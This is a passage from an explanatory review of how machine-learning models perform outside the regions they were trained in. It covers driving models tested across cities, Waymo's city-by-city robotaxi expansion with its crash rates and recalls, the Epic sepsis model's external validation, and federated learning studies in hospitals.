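| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

The adaptation, which adjusts the system during use, closed between 10 and 36 per cent of the gap in path error. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same path error, but the collision rate was more than four times as high in One-North, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Some of the gap may also arise because these districts are harder to drive in than Boston. Testing a network trained in Singapore would show whether they are. *CityGen* (2026), a benchmark that uses Singapore for training and Boston for testing, includes a similar reference model trained on data from both cities.

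In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained one model to imitate human drivers in Boston and another to imitate drivers in Singapore, then tested both in a simulated Singapore. The Boston model reached its goal in 42 per cent of the scenes and the Singapore model in 55 per cent. The change of city therefore accounted for about 13 percentage points, and most of the failures came from learning by imitation from 3,200 short scenes. Without the Singapore model as a reference, the Boston model's entire 58 per cent failure rate could have been blamed on the change of city.

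The researchers then improved the Boston model using only Singapore's map, speed limits and typical traffic density. Copies of the model drove among one another in a simulator built from the map. Each gained a point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a penalty kept it close to its original, human-like behaviour. Success rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on the version. Off-road failures fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of scenes. The same kind of practice in a simulated Boston helped much less in Singapore, so the model needed the new city's map as well as more practice.

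In the main test, copies of the same model drove all the moving vehicles, which is easier than sharing the road with people. Wang and colleagues also say that a map does not capture local driving culture.

One of their examples, in the opposite direction, is a clear case of concept shift. A model trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and collided head-on with another car. Yet *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a model trained only on right-hand traffic in the United States scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a model whose training had included Singapore. The US-trained model learned entirely in simulation, where it was rewarded for progress along the road, and did not copy human drivers. *TerraZero* concludes that the model follows the layout of the lanes and has not memorised a side of the road.

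A model trained in a single place can also fail most of its tasks elsewhere. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three methods trained in one simulated town. In four other towns, they completed on average 14.3, 6.8 and 5.8 per cent of their tasks. The method with the lowest success rate collided at about 5 kilometres per hour, compared with 11 for the other two, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a safer method.

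### Local experts on unfamiliar roads

*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one of several existing local models will suit a new place. It uses a driving planner with one shared add-on module and four local ones, called experts, which were trained on two university campuses, a suburb and a test track. The new places were a research campus, another suburb and an open park.

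The experiment measured how far each planned eight-second path strayed sideways from the initial direction of the lane. Always using the expert from Nagoya, the nearest training area, gave an average of 13.7 metres over the three places. Choosing the best expert for each scene with hindsight would have improved this by only 0.9 metres. The experts were mostly wrong in the same scenes, so routing between them can gain little.

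Merging the experts did not help overall either. Li and colleagues averaged the experts' weights, counting nearby experts more heavily. The result was slightly better on the campus and in the suburb but worse in the park, where the offset rose from 31.9 to 38.9 metres. The overall average offset rose to 15.9 metres.

Training on 20 scenes from the new suburb made a much larger difference. It reduced the average offset on a separate set of test scenes from 12.4 to 6.9 metres, and results also improved in the other two new places. The training also included 200 scenes from the original areas. The total offset over those four areas grew by 0.9 metres with these scenes, compared with 17 to 38 metres without them or another way of protecting earlier skills.

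A small offset does not guarantee good driving. One automatic adaptation method reduced the offset to 3.4 metres by planning almost the same path in every scene. Another hardly moved the car, covering 12 metres in eight seconds. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained on three cities and tested on a fourth. In Singapore, the extra training cut the offset from 8.6 to 5.6 metres, but when the planner controlled a car in a simulator where other traffic reacted, its score fell from 0.858 to 0.598. The simulator score fell in all four withheld cities, so a company that checked only the planned paths would have missed that training on more regions made the driving worse.

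### Noticing an unfamiliar region

A system that cannot drive well in a new place should at least detect that it can't. Engineers can look for warning signs in the model's confidence, in the distance between the new inputs and the training data, and in disagreement between local models.

Confidence is the easiest to measure, but it can rise as inputs become less familiar. Many classifiers calculate a score that grows with distance from the dividing line between two answers. A score of 2 gives a confidence of 88 per cent, and a score of 4 gives 98 per cent. An unfamiliar object that lands far from the line will therefore get a very confident answer.

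Distance from the training data does not have this problem, but it may pick up differences that don't matter and miss ones that do. In *RainShift*, Cape Horn's rainfall inputs were the most similar to North America's, yet the diffusion model trained on North America had its largest relative loss at Cape Horn. In the Amazon Basin, whose inputs were clearly different, it was only about 1 per cent worse than a locally trained model. Rainfall is only one of the inputs, so a distance measure that covers more of them might do better.

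Disagreement between the local models reveals errors when the models make different mistakes. If the dry-city model labels an object a cyclist and the rainy-city model labels it a road sign, at least one is wrong. But if neither was trained on snowploughs, both may label one a lorry, and there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

Li and colleagues used several signals of this kind to choose an expert for each scene:

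| Basis for the choice | Average offset |
|---|---|
| None, always the Nagoya expert | 13.7 m |
| Agreement among five paths from the same expert | 22.8 m |
| How well the expert removes noise from a path | 21.7 m |
| Resemblance of the scene to a training area | 25.6 m |
| Conformal check | 15.9 m |

Agreement was a poor guide because it favoured experts that planned short, overly cautious paths. The network that judged resemblance could tell the four training areas apart perfectly, but it had to assign every scene to one of them, even when none matched. It assigned most of the new scenes to the Hongo campus in Tokyo, whose expert did badly on them. Geographic distance was not dependable either, since the Hongo expert was the worst of the four in a dense urban area close to Hongo.

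The conformal check uses errors on familiar scenes to estimate how far off a planned path could be, and makes no choice if the range is too wide. With a limit of 5 metres, it made no choice in any new scene. That was reasonable in the park, where the Nagoya expert's offset was 31.9 metres, but it also made no choice on the campus, where the offset was 4.5 metres. With a limit of 15 metres, it fell back on the average of the experts' weights. Its statistical guarantee requires new scenes to come from the same source as the familiar ones, and a test showed that they did not.

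These results concern the choice between experts and don't show how often each signal would miss a change of region. To measure that, researchers would have to set a threshold for each signal that rarely raises an alarm in familiar regions, then count how many scenes from new regions fail to raise one.

For pure concept shift, the result of such a test is known in advance, because an alarm that uses only the inputs cannot detect a change in the correct answers. If it goes off for 5 per cent of images in the dry city, it will also go off for 5 per cent in a new city with the same mix of images where turning right on red is forbidden. Comparing local models doesn't help either if the known cities share a rule and only the new one differs.

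Engineers therefore need some correct answers from the new region, for example from staff who review recorded drives. If local rules change the correct answer in 2 per cent of cases, a random sample of 149 reviewed cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If they change it in one case in 1,000, the sample needs about 3,000 cases for the same chance, so it is quicker to find such rare differences by reading the local traffic code.

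## Robotaxis: observations and incident reports from city-by-city deployment

Waymo has launched its driverless taxis city by city since 2020, and its crash statistics and recalls are the main public record of how a driving system performs in new places.

### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo starts in a new city with mapping and testing, then opens rides to the public after safety checks and regulatory approval, according to eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas*. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that Waymo also runs trials on closed courses and tests in phases on public roads. Waymo's employees then take driverless rides before the public can.

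In Denver, Waymo also had to prepare for snow. Quartz (2026) reported that the company did training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. In July 2026, Waymo announced driverless rides for employees in the new cities of Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. About two months later, it admitted the first public riders in all of these except Las Vegas (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city, and the company planned to let them in gradually.

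A robotaxi service that has launched in a city may not cover all of its roads. Waymo added freeways to its service only in 2025, and by late 2026 it offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

The September launches brought the service to 14 cities, and Paoletto counted 15 in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles. More than 1,000 were in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Over a fifth of the fleet is therefore in Los Angeles. The newest cities have contributed very little to the safety record.

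### One driving system for every city

Waymo (2025) describes a single large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, as the basis for its driving software, the simulator that tests that software and the "Critic" that evaluates its driving. Waymo has published nothing that describes a separate model for each city.

Recall documents are better evidence than promotional posts. When a manufacturer recalls a product, it must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, which equipment is affected. Waymo's filings identify the affected vehicles by the generation of the driving system, the software release and whether they can drive without a human, but never by city. In the school-bus recall, for example, Waymo introduced the fault in one release that it deployed across its fleet.

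Waymo adapts its maps and operating limits to local conditions. It can close a road to its cars, or stop them driving there in heavy rain, without retraining anything. A map can supply local rules, such as a ban on turning right on red. Waymo may also tune parts of its software for particular cities without saying so. On the public evidence, though, its deployment is still a release within set limits and doesn't test merging what systems learn in different regions.

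Tesla has long advertised a more general approach, with its chief executive, Elon Musk, promising cars that can drive anywhere using cameras, without a detailed map of each city. But Tesla also started small, opening its robotaxi service in June 2025 in a limited part of Austin with employees on board. It later launched its purpose-built Cybercab in Austin, and NHTSA opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tesla's early service, like Waymo's, provides evidence only about the places where the cars drive. The small launch area doesn't prove that the software would fail elsewhere, since a company may start small out of caution or because it has few cars.

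### Crash rates and how they differ by city

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies and private drivers report different incidents. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

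The researchers therefore started with federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. This left 736 crashes. They then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted, for example, but one where somebody complained of pain and left the scene did not. Only 22 per cent passed this test. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes 89 of them to Waymo, 64 of which happened in driverless operation.

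Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reported that human drivers in the same places and years covered about 222 billion miles and had 4.06 crashes per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 per cent because of chance alone. The researchers' judgement adds uncertainty, but Waymo's rate would have equalled the human one only if they had counted about 203 crashes instead of 64.

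The results varied considerably between cities:

| City | Start of Waymo's service | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2024 | 4% higher |

These percentages depend on how often local human drivers crash as well as how often Waymo's cars do. A rate of 1.5 crashes per million miles would be 50 per cent lower than a human rate of 3 and 75 per cent lower than a human rate of 6. The smaller advantage in San Francisco therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's cars crash more often there than in Phoenix.

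The Austin figure is almost uninformative, because operation there began only in 2024 and IIHS describes the sample as relatively small. If the figure was based on two crashes, for example, Waymo's true rate in Austin could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to almost four times the human rate.

Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive and restricts them in bad weather, while some human drivers in the same city drive through storms. The study ends in December 2024, before Waymo launched its freeway service or opened in San Antonio or Denver, so it can't support claims about those roads or cities.

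Waymo's own figures cover a longer period. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. They had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities, depending on how severe a crash had to be to count.

The advantage also depends on the type of crash. In Waymo's published figures for crashes with a reported injury, the human benchmark implied 262 crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 10. For rear-end crashes, the benchmark was 102 and Waymo's cars had 57.

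No comparable crash rate exists for Waymo's competitors. IIHS notes that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per million miles was falling.

### What a clean record in one city can prove

Suppose the company from the earlier example completes 1 million trips in its dry city without a serious failure. If the true rate of serious failures is p per trip, the probability of this is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3 in a million. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its rate there is no more than about 3 serious failures per million trips.

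Now suppose the cars fail half the time when they meet a flooded road. Floods are very rare in the dry city and much more common in the next one:

| | Dry city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that meet a flooded road | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Floods met per million trips | 0.1 | 100 |
| Failures per million trips | 0.05 | 50 |
| Chance of no failure in 1 million trips | 95% | Practically zero |

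The cars and their software are identical in both cities. The limit of 3 per million was correct for the dry city, but this one hazard produces almost 17 times that rate in the new city.

More driving in the dry city is a slow way to find the problem. The company would need about 60 million trips there for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such failure. In the new city it would need about 60,000, which would produce three failures on average. The best argument for opening one city at a time is that ten similar cities opened together would produce about 30 failures over the same number of trips each.

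However, a few early months without incidents are weak evidence of safety. After 5,000 trips in the new city, there is still a 78 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong. If all those trips took place in the dry season, they provide no evidence about floods.

The company can estimate the risk better by measuring its two parts separately. Weather and road records show how often a city's fast roads flood, and trials on a closed course show how often the cars fail when they encounter water. Multiplying the two would have predicted 50 failures per million trips before the cars carried any passengers. This method only works for hazards that somebody has thought of.

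The calculation also assumes that trips are independent. If several cars with the same software pass the same badly marked construction site in one night, they may all make the same mistake. A million trips then provide less information than a million independent trips would, because many of them test the same few situations.

### Recalls as evidence

Between late 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over five faults. Because the cars run on software and Waymo owns all of them, a recall usually means an update or a new restriction, with no visit to a garage.

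| Fault | Vehicles | What Waymo did across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Updated the software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded, fast roads | 3,791 | Restricted driving by weather and map, 20 April 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Updated the software, 16–29 June 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stopped all freeway trips, November 2026 |
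| Moving off after losing sight of a police officer | 4,488 | Updated the software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

The first three rows come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, and the last two from press accounts of its November filings. The table gives no failure rates because nobody has published how many school buses or construction zones the cars passed without trouble. The explanations of the causes come from Waymo.

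### School buses

Many of the reported school-bus violations happened in Austin, but in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo points to a software release rather than a problem with local roads or rules.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the new method sometimes gave the feature wrong information. A car that had stopped for a school bus would then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the change.

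None of this depends on the city, because the same release went to the whole fleet and every American state requires drivers to stop for school buses that are letting children on or off. A local cluster of violations can also reflect closer monitoring, since a school district with cameras on its buses will record violations that a district without them misses.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The release's first known failure came on 22 September, so any earlier, smaller rollout had not revealed the problem. The company knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It sent the corrected software to all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

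A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to examine whether that correction had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Either the original diagnosis was incomplete or the cars had another fault that produced the same behaviour. In both cases, every city received the same incomplete fix.

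### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Ferrell (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* that the flood swept the car into a creek. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, and estimated that all 3,791 vehicles had it.

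This incident most resembles the worked example. The same car would presumably have driven into the same water in Phoenix. But regions differ in how often a car encounters a flooded road, and central Texas is prone to flash floods, so the risk of harm from this general fault was partly local. A single incident can't show how large the regional difference is, especially because Waymo had been driving in Austin, which has similar weather, since 2024.

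The car recognised the water but responded to it wrongly, so better detection of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude every affected vehicle from more places and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. The response to San Antonio therefore reached cars in all the other cities within hours, but it only restricted where they could go and did not teach them to stop for deep water. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended filing.

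### Freeway construction zones

The freeway incidents show what can happen when a company treats a general fault as a local one. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on the problem, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company's measures included steps to improve the cars' awareness of freeway closures.

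On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up near the construction signs and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

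The two groups of incidents had different triggers. A list of planned closures would help a car that misses a sign on a ramp more than it would help one that misjudges a row of cones. Neither trigger was specific to Arizona or California, because any city with freeways closes lanes for roadworks. The second group of incidents could probably have happened just as easily in Phoenix, Los Angeles or Miami.

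Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. If several cars entered the same closure, these 13 entries may represent only a few situations, and they don't show that the Bay Area is 7/6 as dangerous as Phoenix.

This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it understood the causes. Its software update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software.

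The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing Waymo's filing, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

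These 11 incidents show that the June update had not eliminated the problem. Without mileage figures, comparing them with the 13 in spring can't establish whether the failure rate rose or fell. Waymo had enlarged its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and its cars may have driven many more freeway miles.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, where the department has no authority. This makes sense for a fleet with shared software, since a fault that appears near San Francisco is probably also present in Miami. The recall followed on 19 November, with a permanent remedy still in development. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

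The second recall filed that day concerned a collision on 8 May. An officer directing traffic by hand had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. Apparently, the car no longer followed the signal once the officer was out of sight. That could happen at any intersection where police direct traffic, though there would be more occasions for it in cities with more roadworks or public events.

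### How well bounded release contained the harm

The harm in these cases was mostly small. Neither the freeway incidents nor the school-bus violations behind the 2025 recall caused any reported collisions, and the car in the flood was empty. Waymo has had more serious incidents. For example, Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reported that a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into that collision.

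City-by-city expansion kept the cars away from hazards in cities where they did not yet drive, but it did not confine the faults to one city, because every affected vehicle already had the same software when the first incident came to light. In the spring, restricting freeway driving in Phoenix did not prevent a related mistake in the Bay Area.

Limits on driving conditions worked better. Waymo could withdraw its cars from freeways, or from flood-prone roads in heavy rain, and keep the rest of its service running. These limits matched the faults more closely than city boundaries did. Waymo applied them less than a day after the San Antonio flood, while the software update for police hand signals took about seven weeks to reach the whole fleet.

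To contain a bad software release, a company has to stage the release as well as the expansion. Suppose Waymo had installed its August 2025 software in only a tenth of its cars until the school year was well under way. Finding the first few school-bus violations would have taken about ten times as long. But during the more than six weeks that engineers spent looking for the cause and testing a correction, violations would have accumulated at about a tenth of the rate.

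Waymo's record so far doesn't show how large this benefit would be, because the company usually fixed faults everywhere at about the same time.

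## Hospitals and phones: field studies and surveys of learning at many sites

Hospitals are better than city streets for measuring how a model performs outside the places where it was trained, because hospital records contain both the model's predictions and each patient's later outcome. The best-known case is a model that one company sent to hundreds of hospitals, without any merging.

### The Epic sepsis model

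Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages organs, and patients do better when doctors recognise it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a software vendor that serves more than half of American hospitals, released a model that gives every patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built the model on 405,000 hospital encounters.

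Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

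The alerts were no better. Wong and colleagues found that, with the alert set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or two thirds. About seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors didn't need the warning in most of the other cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two explanations in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. It had also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the American health authorities and left out alerts that came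 after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the findings, and Singh said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

The drop to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a change of hospital and a change of definition. To separate them, researchers would also have to score the Michigan patients by Epic's definition. The hospital probably did matter, since *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model, though differences in method may account for some of that range.

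A later study suggests why such a model performs poorly at other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones before they received treatment. Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so part of its skill may have come from the doctors' own suspicions. An antibiotic order means something different in a hospital that prescribes early than in one that waits for test results, which is a concept shift caused by the staff's habits rather than by the patients.

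### A second version, tuned at each hospital

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original. These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the new version at four health systems as it went into service:

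| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

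The new version was better at every site than the original, which scored the same patients in the background. The original had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

The sites still differed a great deal. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, possibly far fewer. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than those that begin on the ward, which are more complex. The model did worst at the two referral centres, where more cases began on the ward.

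All four sites had fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how much the tuning helped. It also has a bias that any test of a working alarm may have. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and taken cultures, and an alert may prompt doctors to do both. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

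### COVID-19 patients at 20 institutions

In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021), Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues used federated learning to train a model called EXAM at 20 institutions around the world. EXAM uses vital signs, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to predict how much oxygen a patient will need.

The sites differed greatly in size and patient mix. The largest supplied 2,994 of the 16,148 cases and the smallest 24. The three largest together supplied more than half. At one site, 4.9 per cent of patients had tested positive for the virus, while at six sites all of them had.

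EXAM's average AUC was above 0.92 for predicting outcomes 24 and 72 hours ahead. Dayan and colleagues report that this was 16 per cent better on average than the local models, and 38 per cent better in generalisability, meaning performance on patients from other sites. If both figures are relative gains, the local models' AUC averaged roughly 0.79 on patients from their own sites and 0.67 on patients from other sites. At the largest independent test site, EXAM flagged 95 per cent of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours, and falsely flagged about 12 per cent of the others.

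The comparison with local models shows that sharing helped, but not how close EXAM came to pooled training. An average over sites also gives a hospital with 24 cases as much weight as one with 2,994, and almost any shared model would beat one trained on 24 patients.

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated with local models for 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. The substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, and they depended on the kind of model. Federation raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a small neural network and 0.053 for random forests, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simple method that needs little data. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making up for a model that is too complex for a hospital's own data. Comparing federated and local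 versions of the same neural network does not test the easier remedy of training a simpler model locally.

### Brain tumours at 71 sites

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour that affects about 3 people in 100,000, so no hospital sees enough cases to train a good model alone. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a network to outline these tumours on MRI scans, as surgeons and radiotherapists must do before treatment. The study is known for its 71 sites and 6,314 patients, but they had different roles:

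- Sixteen sites had supplied 231 cases to a public collection, which the researchers used to train a starting model.
- Forty-nine sites, with 5,493 cases, then trained the model further by federated learning. The public collection took part as one more participant, so that the model would not forget it.
- Six sites, with 590 cases, took no part in training and served as a test.

The researchers scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas (or volumes, for a whole scan). It is 1 for a perfect match. Gains are relative to the public starting model:

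| Part of the tumour | Starting model's score at all sites | Gain, new patients at participating sites | Gain, sites left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core, the target of surgery | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, the target of radiotherapy | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The paper's summary gives 23 per cent for the whole tumour instead of 16. Results also improved at unfamiliar hospitals, though by less for two of the three parts. But the starting model was trained on only 231 cases, so much of the gain is what you would expect from more than twenty times as much data, however the sites combined it.

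Two further comparisons suggest that a smaller federation might have done nearly as well. An intermediate model, from a stage that covered 2,471 cases at 35 sites, performed about as well as the final one on patients from outside the federation. The researchers also had each of the four largest participants train a local model, starting from the public one, and combined the four models into an ensemble. The ensemble's scores did not differ significantly from the federated model's on any part of the tumour. With 154 test cases, the comparison could have missed a small difference, and the difference for the whole tumour was close to significant.

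Pati and colleagues suggest several reasons. The intermediate model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between experts, which leaves little room for improvement. The four large sites were cancer centres with experienced laboratories. Their models had also inherited some variety from the public starting model. For four hospitals in this position, an ensemble would have been much easier to organise than a federation of 49, although it must run four networks on each scan.

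An ensemble of local models did less well in a much smaller study, *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*. Three hospitals in Hong Kong trained a federated model that outperformed their separate models and the ensemble on scans from mainland China and Germany. The study had only 132 patients in total, so each local model had very little training data.

The glioblastoma study includes no pooled model of its own, but it cites earlier simulations of the same task in which federated training performed almost identically to pooled training.

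It does provide a real example of a faulty site. One hospital, Site 48, had contributed 46 cases with badly drawn outlines. During training, the staff noticed errors only if they visibly lowered the shared model's score, and these did not. Someone found them afterwards by looking for sites where the model scored unusually low. The shared model kept improving regardless, probably because the site was so small, but nobody knows how much better it would have been without those cases.

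### Local, federated and pooled models compared

Where researchers can gather the data in one place, they can compare all three kinds of model on the same patients. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* did this for two centres of the University of Florida's health system, in Gainesville and Jacksonville. The federated model used SCAFFOLD, the method that corrects each site's training steps for client drift. These are the AUCs for predicting, before an operation, which patients would need a long stay in intensive care:

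| Model | Gainesville patients | Jacksonville patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Gainesville | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Trained in Jacksonville | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Federated | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Pooled | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Each local model lost 8 to 10 points in the other city, even within one health system. The federated model avoided most of that loss, but in Jacksonville both the local and pooled models did slightly better. On this measure, a hospital there that wanted only to serve its own patients would have had no reason to join the federation.

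The benefit can be just as uneven in a federation of three. *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* reports on a skin cancer model for patients in Cologne, Bonn and Munich. Federated training raised the AUC in Munich by 63 per cent and lowered it by up to 2 per cent in the other two cities. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the earlier model must have scored 0.61 or less in Munich, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

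For simpler statistics, federated and pooled results can be practically the same. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* repeated eight published health studies of 159 to 53,423 participants each and found results similar to the originals. Most of these analyses estimated how strongly a risk factor is linked to an outcome, which takes a model with far fewer weights than reading a scan does.

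### Access to data, and the work it takes

The clearest observed benefit of federated learning is access to more cases. The glioblastoma federation gave its model access to 5,493 cases that stayed in their hospitals, compared with 231 in the public collection it started from. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, which deals with anal cancer, gives the same reason for federating, noting that patients with rare cancers are scattered across many hospitals and countries.

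Even with federation, each hospital's ethics board had to approve the use of its data, and security officers questioned the researchers and reviewed the software. Every site had to prepare its scans in the same way and follow the same written rules for drawing outlines. In a later survey, 96 per cent of the participating sites called the instructions for preparing data essential. Training also stopped at times because of faults nobody had yet traced, and tracing faults is harder when the people running the project can't look at the data. Pati and colleagues call all this work a "huge roadblock" for future studies unless software takes over some of it. The researchers also collected 332 of the 590 test cases in one place to make evaluation easier, so not all the scans stayed at their original sites.

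Keeping records in the hospital also does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker may be able to extract training data from the model's weights. The glioblastoma project relied on encrypted connections, protected hardware and trust among its members, but did not test how much the finished model reveals about its training data. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* reviewed 68 studies and found that 36 used no privacy protection beyond leaving the data where they were.

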